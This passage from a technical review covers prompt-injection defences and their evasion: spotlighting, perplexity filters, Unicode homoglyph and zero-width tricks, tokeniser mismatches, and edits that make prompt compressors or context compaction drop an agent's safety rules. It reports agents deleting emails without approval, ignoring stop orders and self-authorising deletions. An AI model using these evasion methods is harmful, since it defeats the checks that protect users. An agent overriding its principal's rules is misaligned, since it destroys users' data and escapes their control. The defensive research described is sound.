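A second defence, spotlighting, inserts a special marker every eight characters in untrusted text and tells the model to treat marked text as data. This cut the success rate of random-token attacks from 84.4% to zero on Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 99.4% to 3.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It seemed to work mainly by disrupting how the model splits the payload into tokens. But when attackers optimised against spotlighting on Gemini 2.0, their random-token payloads succeeded 64.8% of the time.

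### Ordinary perplexity and repeated text

Later payloads can have ordinary perplexity. Li and Liu (2025) report in *Logit-Gap Steering* that a perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but lowered that of their own suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

An attacker can also lower the perplexity of a strange text by repeating it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 ordinary finance documents and 100 malicious ones. Each malicious document combined a readable payload with a short machine-chosen string that helped it appear in search results. The ordinary documents had an average perplexity of 46.6, and the malicious ones 154.1. Duplicating the malicious text once lowered its perplexity to 14.4, far below that of the ordinary documents.

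Repeating a passage lowers its perplexity because a model that has just read the passage can predict the second copy almost perfectly. The copy adds many tokens with near-zero surprisal, which roughly halves the average surprisal and so reduces the perplexity to about its square root. The square root of 154.1 is 12.4, close to the measured 14.4.

A windowed filter should be harder to fool with repeated text, because the first copy keeps its full surprisal and the filter looks only for the strangest window. Chang, Bao and colleagues measured whole documents, so their result is evidence only against the plain filter. The windowed filter could still miss these documents, though, because many of the machine-chosen tokens are common words such as "business". An operator could delete duplicate passages before measuring perplexity, or flag very low perplexity as well, but logs, forms and tables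 also contain a lot of harmless repetition.

### When the detector and the model split text differently

A detector can also fail because its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may split words differently from the main model's tokeniser. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TokenBreak, an attack that makes small changes to words so that a protective classifier no longer recognises them, although the main model can still work out their meaning. Unlike gibberish, such a payload may contain an ordinary command, which the detector misses because of how its tokeniser splits the altered words.

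Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, offers more ways to create a mismatch. A homoglyph looks like another character, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a". Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. Substituting homoglyphs or inserting zero-width characters leaves the page looking the same to a person, but a tokeniser receives different characters and produces different tokens.

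The remedy is to normalise the text, converting such variants to one plain form, before either the detector or the model reads it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, describes a typical sequence. The software first replaces look-alike letters using a table. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses extra spaces.

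The table is necessary because the standard conversions do not cover look-alike letters from other alphabets. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC, a common Unicode conversion, against a look-alike attack on another detector of AI-written text. The attack succeeded 41% of the time both before and after the conversion. A developer who adds only NFKC may wrongly believe that the problem is solved.

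A short table of look-alike characters can work better than a long one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared a hand-picked table of 47 character pairs with the full list of look-alikes that Unicode publishes. The full list undid 98.0% of the substitutions and the short table 61.8%, but only the short table restored detection. The full list also raised false alarms on ordinary human writing for four of nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none. Zero-width characters were easier to handle, since removing them restored 97% of documents exactly and brought one detector's false alarm rate from 98.5% back to 1.0%.

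### What normalisation achieves and costs

Detectors of AI-written text have a different task from injection detectors, so those results mainly show that the cleaning works. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured the effect of cleaning on injection directly. They built a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, hid instructions in them in five ways and had a retrieval system answer questions from them. Normalisation cut the success rate of instructions hidden with zero-width characters from 23.2% to 7.8%. It added about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second.

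Normalisation did little against the other hiding places. Instructions in invisible page elements, for example, succeeded 34.0% of the time without normalisation and 33.1% with it. Removing those elements was the remedy, but that had almost no effect on zero-width characters. Normalisation also missed some characters inside blocks of code, which software often leaves untouched because changing a character can break a program. Odd characters in code accounted for 31% of the attacks that still succeeded after Guo and Wei applied their defences.

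A language model can find such disguises without a table, but it takes much longer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a system that reads security logs. A model with a simple classification prompt caught 25% of disguised injections that used look-alike letters and 40% of those that used zero-width characters. Adding a layer of model-based checks raised these figures to 95% and 100%, with one false alarm on harmless log entries. But the median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each entry that passed needed three model calls in a row. The timings come from a different system than Guo and Wei's, but the difference is large enough that normalisation is the obvious first step.

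A perplexity filter is a poor substitute for decoding disguised text. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks disguised by ciphers, Base64 or translation into Zulu. A perplexity filter stopped only 28.67% of them, while a guard designed to recover the hidden request stopped 94.05%. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a test for the same kind of disguise that takes little compute, which is to look for a low number of characters per token. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary from frequent combinations of characters, so they split ordinary prose into fairly long tokens and a cipher into many short ones. The test probably works less well on GCG suffixes, because a search can assemble them from whole vocabulary tokens that are as long as ordinary words.

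The safest arrangement is to normalise the text once and pass the same string to both the detector and the model. If the detector checks a normalised copy and the model receives the original, the detector has approved a text that the model never receives. Sharing one string limits how much normalisation can change, since the model may need the accents in a French contract or the exact characters in a code file.

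*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a compromise in a filter for agents' tools. The filter decodes common encodings, then searches four versions of every input, including the original and a normalised one, so one of the four can be the exact text that the model will get.

The original text is also worth keeping because the disguise is itself evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and cleaned texts, logging every character that the cleaning removed and raising an alert if the raw version contained hidden characters. *ResumeShield* (2026), a tool that screens job applications, reports invisible characters and words that mix alphabets. Its scoring prevents an accumulation of weak signals from pushing an application to the top of the risk scale, since a false alarm can lose a real applicant a job. *DeBERTa-ConPara*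 normalises text only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data as well would remove the disguised examples from which the detector could learn.

Two tokenisers can split the same text differently even after normalisation, so *Unvalidated Trust* also recommends testing whether the safety model and the production model handle unusual characters alike. The researchers who found TokenBreak suggest training the classifier on altered words and choosing one with a Unigram tokeniser, which selects the most probable way to split a word and resisted their attack. A compressor or summariser that runs after the detector will still change the text, so the final check has to come after all such steps.

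### How much gibberish matters now

None of this cleaning affects suffixes made of ordinary keyboard characters, which are the kind used in the most useful recent comparison. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Kale and Vishwanath also used. In each of four settings, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for 80 pairs in total. The gibberish attack placed GCG tokens before and after a plain statement of the goal. In the readable attack, TAP, a language model wrote persuasive injections and revised them after each attempt.

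Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gibberish from GCG succeeded in about 24% of attempts and readable text from TAP in about 45%. Random characters around the goal did worse than GCG's, so unusual text alone was not enough. Against GPT-5, gibberish succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and readable text in just under 5%. The attacker had no access to GPT-5's gradients, so the gibberish came from searches on the smaller open models, while TAP could work on GPT-5 directly. This put GCG at somewhat of a disadvantage, but a real attacker would also lack those gradients.

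Hofer and colleagues then tested suffixes that worked on Qwen3-4B on other models. On a selected set of 20 pairs, the suffixes succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these models date from 2025, and the study does not cover their successors.

The low figures may partly reflect a weak search method. In one test, choosing replacements at random worked about as well as using GCG's gradients, so a better method could probably find stronger strings.

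Training can also make a model more resistant to random-token attacks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several kinds of successful injections, including random-token ones. In the email scenario, the success rate of new random-token attacks fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, it fell from 98.6% to zero. TAP still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, and a perplexity filter would have stopped few of those attacks.

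For large commercial models, then, gibberish seems less dangerous than readable text. Small open models are more exposed because an attacker can download one and run the search on it directly. Assistants often use small models to embed documents or shorten prompts, and a string can mislead one of these components without affecting the main model. A windowed perplexity filter is still useful to operators who rely on such components, if they base its threshold on their own files and send flagged text to a second check instead of discarding it.

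## Small edits that change what a prompt compressor keeps

A prompt compressor shortens the prompt before the main model reads it. An attacker can change which words the compressor keeps by putting a few synonyms or misspellings in a document, without using a command or gibberish.

### Deleting tokens or turning them into vectors

A deletion compressor scores each token's importance, removes the lowest-scoring tokens and passes on the rest (*SecurityLingua*, 2025). The score is usually surprisal, a measure of how hard the token was for a language model to predict from the words before it. A predictable token adds little information, so the main model can probably do without it. Selective Context and LLMLingua, the two deletion compressors in most of the attack experiments below, both use surprisal. According to Liu and colleagues, such filters can shorten a prompt up to twentyfold, and several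 popular agent toolkits, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, offer compression modules.

In "i want english food", the example used earlier to explain perplexity, "english" and "i" have the highest surprisals, so a compressor told to keep half the tokens would pass on "i english". *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) points out that the result only has to make sense to a language model, not to a person. Some compressors also take the user's question into account, so they can keep a predictable word if the answer depends on it.

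A soft compressor instead uses a trained model to turn the long prompt into a few vectors (lists of numbers), which the main model receives in place of the original tokens. Liu and colleagues put the reduction at 4 to 480 times. An operator can read a prompt shortened by deletion to check that it still contains the ban on outside email, but can't check a set of vectors this way.

Soft compression can also weaken a model's safety training, even if nobody has tampered with the text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused harmful prompts substantially less often with compression than without it, while still refusing almost no harmless prompts. The size of the drop varied with the model and the compressor, but refusals fell on both HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

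*SecurityLingua* uses compression as a defence. Its compressor is meant to expose the intention behind a jailbreak by removing the noise around it. This works only if the compressor's token scores take security into account. A compressor that keeps the most surprising tokens would tend to keep a gibberish suffix and delete the ordinary words next to it.

### Ten items and five places

Suppose a compressor has to reduce ten items, which could be tokens, phrases or sentences, to five. Five trusted items come from the operator and score 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2. Five untrusted items come from a supplier's document and score 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1. The compressor keeps the five highest-scoring items, which score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The operator's ban on outside email scores 5, so it is the lowest-scoring item kept.

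The supplier now rewords two items, which raises their scores from 3 to 7.5 and from 2 to 6.5. The five highest scores are now 9, 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, so the compressor drops the ban, although nobody edited it. The reworded items need not mention email or rules. The supplier also loses the untrusted item scored 6, which may not matter to an attacker.

The damage depends on the budget:

| Items that may stay | Trusted items kept before the edits | Trusted items kept after the edits |
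|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9, 7 | 9, 7 |
| 5 | 9, 7, 5 | 9, 7 |
| 6 | 9, 7, 5, 4 | 9, 7 |
| 7 | 9, 7, 5, 4 | 9, 7, 5 |
| 9 | 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 |

With a budget of seven, the compressor keeps the ban, but the operator now loses the item scored 4 because of the edits. With a budget of four, the edits change nothing for the operator, because the compressor would have dropped the ban anyway. With a budget of nine, the compressor keeps all the trusted items.

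The result also depends on the text around the edits. If the operator had worded the ban so that it scored 6.8, it would have kept fifth place despite the edits. A second harmless document with high-scoring items could have pushed the ban out with no attacker involved.

In a real compressor, a token's surprisal depends on the tokens before it, so an edit can also change the scores of later tokens. The example also assumes that trusted and untrusted text share one budget. If the operator's instructions had their own budget, the supplier's edits could displace only other retrieved text.

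### Why the document alone cannot settle the matter

A content-based detector's verdict on the supplier's document x is a function of x alone, d(x). Whether the document does harm depends on more than x:

harm = h(x, T, B, q)

Here T is the rest of the prompt, B is the budget and q is the user's question, which matters if the compressor uses it. The edited document is the same in every row of the table, but it removes the ban when the budget is five and makes no difference to the operator when the budget is four or nine. Any verdict d(x) gives must therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases. A larger detector or more training examples would not help, because the missing information is not in the document.

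So with a compressor, the right verdict depends on the user's request, as it did for the sentence about sending a completed report. It also depends on a setting that an engineer may change to save money.

This argument rules out a perfect detector but gives no error rate. An operator who always uses the same compressor, budget and instructions could build a check for that setup. But to predict what will be dropped, the check would have to reproduce the compressor's scoring, and running the compressor and inspecting its output would be simpler.

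A detector can also check whether somebody has tampered with the text. Misspelled words, stray punctuation and invisible characters are in the document whatever the budget. Such a detector would flag the supplier's document in every row of the table, including the rows where it is harmless, and an operator might be happy with that. It would fail if effective edits left no trace, or if documents nobody has tampered with contained the same oddities. Experiments are therefore needed to show how visible the edits have to be.

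### How well the edits worked

In *CompressionAttack*, posted in October 2025 and revised in November, Liu and colleagues tested deletion compressors on two tasks. In the first, the main model read descriptions of five competing products or software tools and recommended one. In the second, it answered a question from a Wikipedia passage. The attackers could not see inside the main model, and they estimated word scores with a freely available substitute such as GPT-2.

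They changed a word's spelling, swapped in look-alike characters or inserted separators that made the tokeniser split the word differently. In other edits, they replaced words with synonyms, added punctuation or inserted connecting words such as "notably". For products, they also tried changing the adjectives and adverbs next to important features. They required the edited text to stay similar to the original.

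With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model giving the answers, the ranges across these kinds of edit were as follows.

| Outcome | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's product becomes the first choice | 65–70% | 63–69% |
| Previous first choice loses its place | 95–98% | 92–98% |
| Wrong answer to a question | 73–80% | 55–62% |
| Product task, no attack | 24% | 19% |
| Question task, no attack | 16% | 13% |

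On average, the attack succeeded in 82% of product cases and 68% of questions, compared with 22% and 15% when the text was unedited. Adding an open command to choose a product worked only 36% of the time, though the command was crude.

The 82% average combines two aims, dislodging the favourite and promoting a particular product. Dislodging the favourite is easier because any of the four other products can replace it, but it requires editing the favourite's own description, which a rival seller usually cannot do. A seller who can edit only their own page has to promote their own product, which succeeded in 63% to 70% of cases.

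The edits could also have influenced the main model directly. Even without a compressor, praise next to a product's features might lead the model to recommend it, and a garbled feature might count against it. The main comparisons cannot separate this influence from the effect of deletion because they do not include runs in which the model read the edited text uncompressed. This objection applies less to synonyms than to added praise. Synonyms alone displaced the favourite in 88% of cases and promoted the attacker's product in 59%.

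### Do larger models resist?

On the question task, the attack's success rate averaged 45% for Qwen3-14B and 40% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 66% to 77% for the four other models. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the better reasoning and alignment of larger models. But the attack succeeded almost as often on Llama-3-70B (66%) as on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (68%). The Qwen3 models may differ for a reason other than size, for instance because they knew more of the answers without reading the Wikipedia passages.

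Such knowledge does not help with a product the model has never encountered. On Qwen3-32B, the edits still displaced the favourite product in 85% to 98% of cases.

A stronger model does not make up for ordinary compression losses either. *Relevant but Incomplete* examined deletion compressors that choose passages by relevance and so drop sentences that the remaining text refers to. A compressed prompt might keep "she moved there in 1911" but lose the sentence that identifies her and the place. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 was 8.8 percentage points less accurate on compressed text than on text that kept both supporting paragraphs. A small classifier that restored the most needed sentences raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a similar test by 4.7 points. The share of text kept rose only from 30% to 31%, so keeping slightly more text can help a good deal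 if the right sentences are added.

### Attacks on soft compressors and on coding agents

Liu and colleagues attacked two soft compressors, ICAE and AutoCompressors, using full access to their internal values. The attack changed the product recommendation as intended in 65% of cases, compared with 9% without an attack, and produced a wrong answer in 87%, compared with 27%.

These figures are harder to apply to real systems. Some versions of the attack altered the numbers that represent the text, which an outsider who can only publish a document cannot do directly. One of the models also sometimes returned an empty reply. The question task counted any answer other than the correct one as a successful attack, so an empty reply would have counted too.

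Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the deletion attack in real applications. In the coding agents Cursor and Cline, they made five edits to the long description of an image-processing tool. When asked for code to detect pedestrians, GPT-5 then chose a different tool. In a locally run assistant, six edits to a profile of Kamala Harris made DeepSeek-R1 switch its recommended presidential candidate to Donald Trump, and edits to a description of Nvidia made it recommend Nvidia stock instead of Apple.

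The Cursor demonstration shows what could happen to a coding agent whose operator adds a compressor like LLMLingua. Cursor is closed-source, so the researchers ran LLMLingua on a separate server and had Cursor call it. The demonstration therefore does not show a weakness in Cursor as its users receive it. Each of these demonstrations is a single example, with no success rate over repeated attempts.

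### What the defence tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested perplexity filters, two models called StruQ and SecAlign, and GPT-5 as a judge, and concluded that existing defences are ineffective. The table gives the published detection rates for edits aimed at deletion compressors.

| Defence | Edits promoting a product | Edits demoting a product | Edits causing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
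| Perplexity of the whole text | 3.5–12% | 0% | 1.8–2.5% |
| Perplexity in windows | 7.5–13% | 0% | 2.5% |
| StruQ | 7.5–10% | 1.5–5% | 3.6–5.2% |
| SecAlign | 1.5–5% | 5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 5–17% | 1.5–6.5% | 6.1–8.2% |

The perplexity filters probably failed on demoted products because they look only for unusually high surprisal, and demoting a product involves lowering it. Deletion compressors keep tokens with high surprisal, so an attacker who wants a feature to disappear tries to make it less surprising. Promoting a product requires raising the surprisal of its features, and the filters did catch some of these edits.

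StruQ and SecAlign are methods for training a language model to resist injected commands, not detectors. StruQ puts the user's instruction and the untrusted data into separate channels. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Models trained either way produce replies rather than alarms, so their "detection rates" presumably count the attacks that failed.

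In the test, these hardened models replaced the main model, so they read the prompt after compression. The compressed prompt contained no command to resist, and training against commands cannot restore a feature that the compressor has deleted. Their low rates show that this kind of hardening does not protect against a loss earlier in the system. The rates do not show whether a detector could have spotted the edits.

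More discouragingly, GPT-5 caught at most 17% of any kind of edit when asked to look for anything unnatural or incoherent in the text. However, it was not asked to search specifically for misspelled words or odd characters. Liu and colleagues also give no false alarm rates for any of the defences, so it is unclear whether a stricter setting would have caught more edits without raising too many false alarms.

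These defences did not include a dedicated injection classifier such as ProtectAI-v2 or Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas's results give little reason to expect one to catch these edits, because they do not contain even a harmlessly worded command. ProtectAI-v2 might still flag a heavily edited document if it looks incoherent enough.

### How visible the edits are

Many of the edits look like typing errors or odd word choices. In the share-buying example, "hardware" has become "madware", and Nvidia "reported Moolah of $46.7 billion". A human editor would notice these changes, and a spelling checker would flag at least some of them.

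Published scores differ on how visible the edits are. Liu and colleagues gave the edits for deletion compressors an average stealth score of 0.883 out of 1, based on how many characters had changed and how similar the meaning remained. Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, tested an adapted version of the attack and measured a visible difference of 35% to 43% between the original and edited prose. The two scales are not directly comparable, and Wang was presenting a rival method promoted as invisible.

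Some of the traces are easy to remove. The normalisation described in the previous section would replace look-alike letters and unusual spaces with standard ones, and a spelling corrector could fix some of the misspellings. Doing this before compression would also stop those edits from changing what the compressor keeps, but it might damage product names and code, which contain many strings that aren't in any dictionary.

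Synonyms and connecting words leave no such trace. Inserting connecting words alone displaced the favourite product in 73% of cases. When Liu and colleagues raised the required similarity to the original text from nothing to 95%, wrong answers on the question task fell from 83% to 62%, but favourites still lost their place in 96% of cases, down from 98%. Looking for tampering should therefore catch careless attackers, but a patient one can choose edits that resemble ordinary writing.

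### Measuring the loss that an attacker adds

*When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be a later version of this work, describes the problem more generally. In its setting, an agent compresses trusted and untrusted text under a shared budget, as in the example with ten items. An attacker who changes only the untrusted text can then make the compressor discard safety rules or evidence needed for the task.

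They call the damage adversarial information loss. It is the extra harm to the final result beyond what compression would have caused anyway:

adversarial information loss = harm after compressing the edited text − harm after compressing the original text

The subtraction matters because compression causes errors even without an attacker. Doing it roughly on the earlier averages reduces the attack's effect from 82% to 60 percentage points for products and from 68% to 53 points for questions.

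In the new attack, COMA, the attacker searches for edits using their own substitute compressors and main models, then uses those edits against a system whose internals they cannot see. Across three tasks and six compressors, COMA succeeded in 71% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative. Keeping a system's choice of compressor secret is therefore weak protection.

Liu and colleagues note that the edited words need not survive compression. A detector placed before the compressor receives a document without a command, and one placed after it may receive a prompt missing both the rule and the edits. Neither can detect the loss without information that the rule should have been there.

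### Invisible characters that spoil a summary

The same effect can protect published text from being copied. Wang's method, CAPE, appeared in July 2026 and is meant for publishers who do not want crawlers to summarise and reuse their articles. It inserts characters that readers cannot see but that cause a language model to produce a garbled or incomplete version when it tries to condense the page.

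CAPE first uses an openly available model to search for damaging sequences of invisible characters. It then adapts them to a commercial model, using up to 100 queries for each text. The added sequence is a twentieth as long as the text. Wang measured how much key information disappeared when two commercial models compressed the altered texts.

| Text | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 56.4% | 51.9% |
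| Code | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| Dialogue | 53.5% | 44.1% |

Random invisible characters caused losses of at most 1.4%, so the damage depended on the choice and placement of the characters. The method also worked on deletion compressors, with losses of 65.1% on Selective Context and 61.2% on LLMLingua. In an agent built with the LangGraph toolkit, accuracy on later tasks dropped by 59.7%, compared with 2.1% for random characters.

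Because a publisher does not know which system will read a page, Wang joined the sequences made for GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, LangGraph and GitHub Copilot into one. The combined sequence still caused information losses of 34% to 57% on all four systems.

A supplier could use the method just as well against a customer. A contract edited this way would look normal to the customer's lawyer, but the office assistant might miss the late-delivery terms. Whether the edit is protection or an attack depends on who is entitled to a faithful summary, and no detector can determine that from the text alone.

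Software should still be able to detect this tampering easily, because zero-width characters are invisible only to people and few ordinary documents contain so many of them. Wang assumes that crawlers pass text on without cleaning it, but acknowledges that a crawler could delete these characters before compression. The experiments did not test this. For an office assistant that reads contracts, deleting them would do little harm.

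### What compression loses without an attacker

The losses from ordinary compression are large enough to hide an attack. *Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) measures them with CompressAgent, a benchmark that compresses only an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. It covers nine sets of instructions for jobs such as approving refunds, restocking an inventory and arranging meetings across time zones. Software checked whether each of 15,525 runs ended in the right state and followed the rules. The three Qwen models tested succeeded in 93.8% of runs with uncompressed instructions.

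The table gives the success rates when the compressors aimed to keep the stated share of the instructions.

| Method | 75% kept | 50% kept | 35% kept | 25% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select whole sections | 92.4% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| Select individual obligations | 80.4% | 49.5% | 39.0% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Rewrite with a language model | 92.7% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
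| Cut off the end | 55.4% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| LLMLingua | not tested | 10.0% | not tested | 0% | 0% |

LLMLingua did so badly partly because none of its 27 compressed texts kept every name the agent needed, such as the names of tools. At half length, nearly half of the runs failed because the software could no longer read the format of the agent's output. *AGORA* attributes such failures to surprisal scoring, which ranks the tokens that carry an agent's actions lowest. A tool name or a bracket is predictable because it recurs so often, but the software needs it. Hou and Yang tested one version of LLMLingua, which used GPT-2 for scoring, so a better-adapted compressor might do less damage.

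The number of tokens kept does not explain the differences in success rates. At a target of 35%, selecting whole sections left about 503 tokens, as did rewriting, yet one method succeeded in 47.0% of runs and the other in 19.9%. Results also varied widely between sets of instructions. At that budget, selecting obligations beat rewriting by 84 percentage points on incident triage and lost by 22.7 points on access delegation. Its average advantage of 19 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Operators therefore have to test a compressor on their own instructions, since its average performance on other people's may be a poor predictor.

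Almost all the failures in this benchmark were easy to notice. Of 9,992 failed runs, 79.7% failed through tool execution and 20.0% through unreadable output. Losing the ban on outside email would be harder to notice because the email tool works just as well with an outside address, so an operator who watches only for errors could miss it.

One method, which selects obligations, can warn before the agent starts that the token budget is too small. It lists the agent's essential duties and their dependencies, calculates how many tokens they need, and labels the result "best effort" if the budget is smaller. With prompts compressed to half length, agents with enough room for all the listed duties succeeded in 85.3% of runs, compared with 31.6% for those without. The label warns only about space. Because the automatic extractor that makes the list may overlook a duty, a result without the label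 may still be missing one.

A generous budget reduces the savings. With 75% of the instructions kept, rewriting reduced the agent's total input by 21.6% and its cost by 19.2%, and selecting whole sections saved slightly less. Neither method made the agent faster. Hou and Yang tested no attacks, so it is unknown whether a budget that preserves nearly all ordinary performance would also withstand edits designed to use up the remaining places.

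## Summaries that drop an agent's rules

Context compaction, which summarises an agent's older history, can drop a rule just as a prompt compressor can. Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research (Fortune, 2026), reported such a loss in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. She said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue ordered it to stop three times within about three minutes, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

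The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction as a result. No attacker was involved. This explanation rests on her own report, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as her account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act once her own instruction was gone. The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun.

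Her account fits the way OpenClaw stores text. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, writes in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that the software reloads certain files from disk, so rules in those files survive compaction. Yue had typed her rule into the chat, so it was only in the conversation history. Other agents face the same risk. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use summaries to shorten long sessions. By default, Docker's agent starts compacting when a session fills an estimated 90% of the context window, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*.

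### Re-creating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The test inbox held 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), and the software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion. The researchers continued from each of 20 summaries five times, with a differently worded prompt each time, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100.

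After compaction, the summary still contained the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%). Five sessions share each summary, so the 100 sessions amount to far fewer than 100 independent trials.

Comparing the agent's behavior before and after compaction is also imperfect, because after compaction the agent was further into the task and closer to the point where deleting is the obvious next step. A better test used the same summaries and mailbox but repeated the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule seems to account for more than half of them. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while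 calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Models can also become less likely to obey a prohibition while it is still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with positive requirements stayed at 100%. Gamage's explanation is that a model that follows a positive requirement adds examples to the history that it can later copy, but obeying a prohibition adds none. This decay might have contributed to what happened in Yue's inbox, though gpt-oss-120b kept to the rule for 100,000 tokens before compaction.

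### Chen's benchmark of lost rules

Chen's *Governance Decay*, from June 2026, covers more rules and models. Its benchmark, ConstraintRot, has nine tasks in which an agent receives a rule and later a request that would break it. The rules restrict actions such as emailing outside addresses, spending above a limit or deploying software to an unapproved region. Software checks the agent's tool calls for violations without executing them, so the violation count does not depend on another model's judgment.

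Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models. The agents never broke the rule when they could see it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, and the worst model broke it in 59%. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped the rule. If these figures describe the same episodes, the summaries dropped the rule about 79% of the time (0.30 / 0.38).

An agent without the rule can still refuse an action that safety training discourages. Chen found that compaction did little damage to norms of that kind and mainly affected soft rules, which depend on the deployment. For example, a model has no basis for applying a company's ban on outside email unless someone tells it about the ban.

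Putting the rule back after compaction brought violations to 0% on all seven models. This indicates that the gap between 0% and 38% came from losing the rule, rather than from harder tasks or weaker models. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in the main test when it worked from its own summaries, which preserved the rules. When LangMem, a memory library for agents, wrote the summaries instead, the same model broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs. Whether an agent follows its rules in these tests therefore depends heavily on the component that summarises its history.

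Chen's agents always followed the rule when it was present, but gpt-oss-120b sometimes deleted emails even then. The inbox task may have put more pressure on the agent to break the rule, because the scripted user kept urging it to continue a job that encouraged deletion.

The violation rate also depended on how the context was shortened. Violations occurred in 38% of episodes when only recent messages were kept, 36% with staged summaries and 26% with an ordinary summary. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations because that turn contained the rule, but it would not protect a rule that a user adds halfway through a session. Repeated summarising made violations more common, and they reached 78% after four rounds.

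Rules in the system prompt were safe as long as the software left that prompt out of compaction. In a comparison of defences on five soft tasks, agents with the rule in the system prompt never broke it, while unprotected agents broke it in 40% of episodes. But only the operator controls the system prompt. A user's request, like Yue's, or a rule that the agent reads from a memory file or a tool is usually in the part of the history that gets summarised.

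### Longer histories and real coding sessions

Chen's results might exaggerate the problem, because Chen used tighter summary budgets than deployed agents do, and the summaries lost more rules as the budget shrank. However, real summaries can also be very short. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's compaction prompt reduced 10,000 tokens of tool-using work to 672 tokens on average, and 100,000 tokens to 857. Since the summary hardly grows, it has to leave out more as a session gets longer, and that may include the rules.

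The researchers inserted rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. At 10,000 tokens, the compactors kept up to about 90% of the rules in tool-using sessions. At the full length, they kept 17% on average across all the settings tested. The deletion compressor LLMLingua-2 kept almost none.

Whether a summary kept a rule depended heavily on where the user stated it. The table gives the share of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept in tool-using sessions with the prompt from the inbox experiment.

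| Position of the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The request to summarise comes at the end of the history, close to any recent rules. A standing rule usually comes at the beginning, which is the worst position. Calling the rule important helped somewhat, and so did repeating it, though the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

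Many of these histories were separate conversations joined together, which may make a rule look like a leftover from a finished topic. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the coding sessions that followed. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

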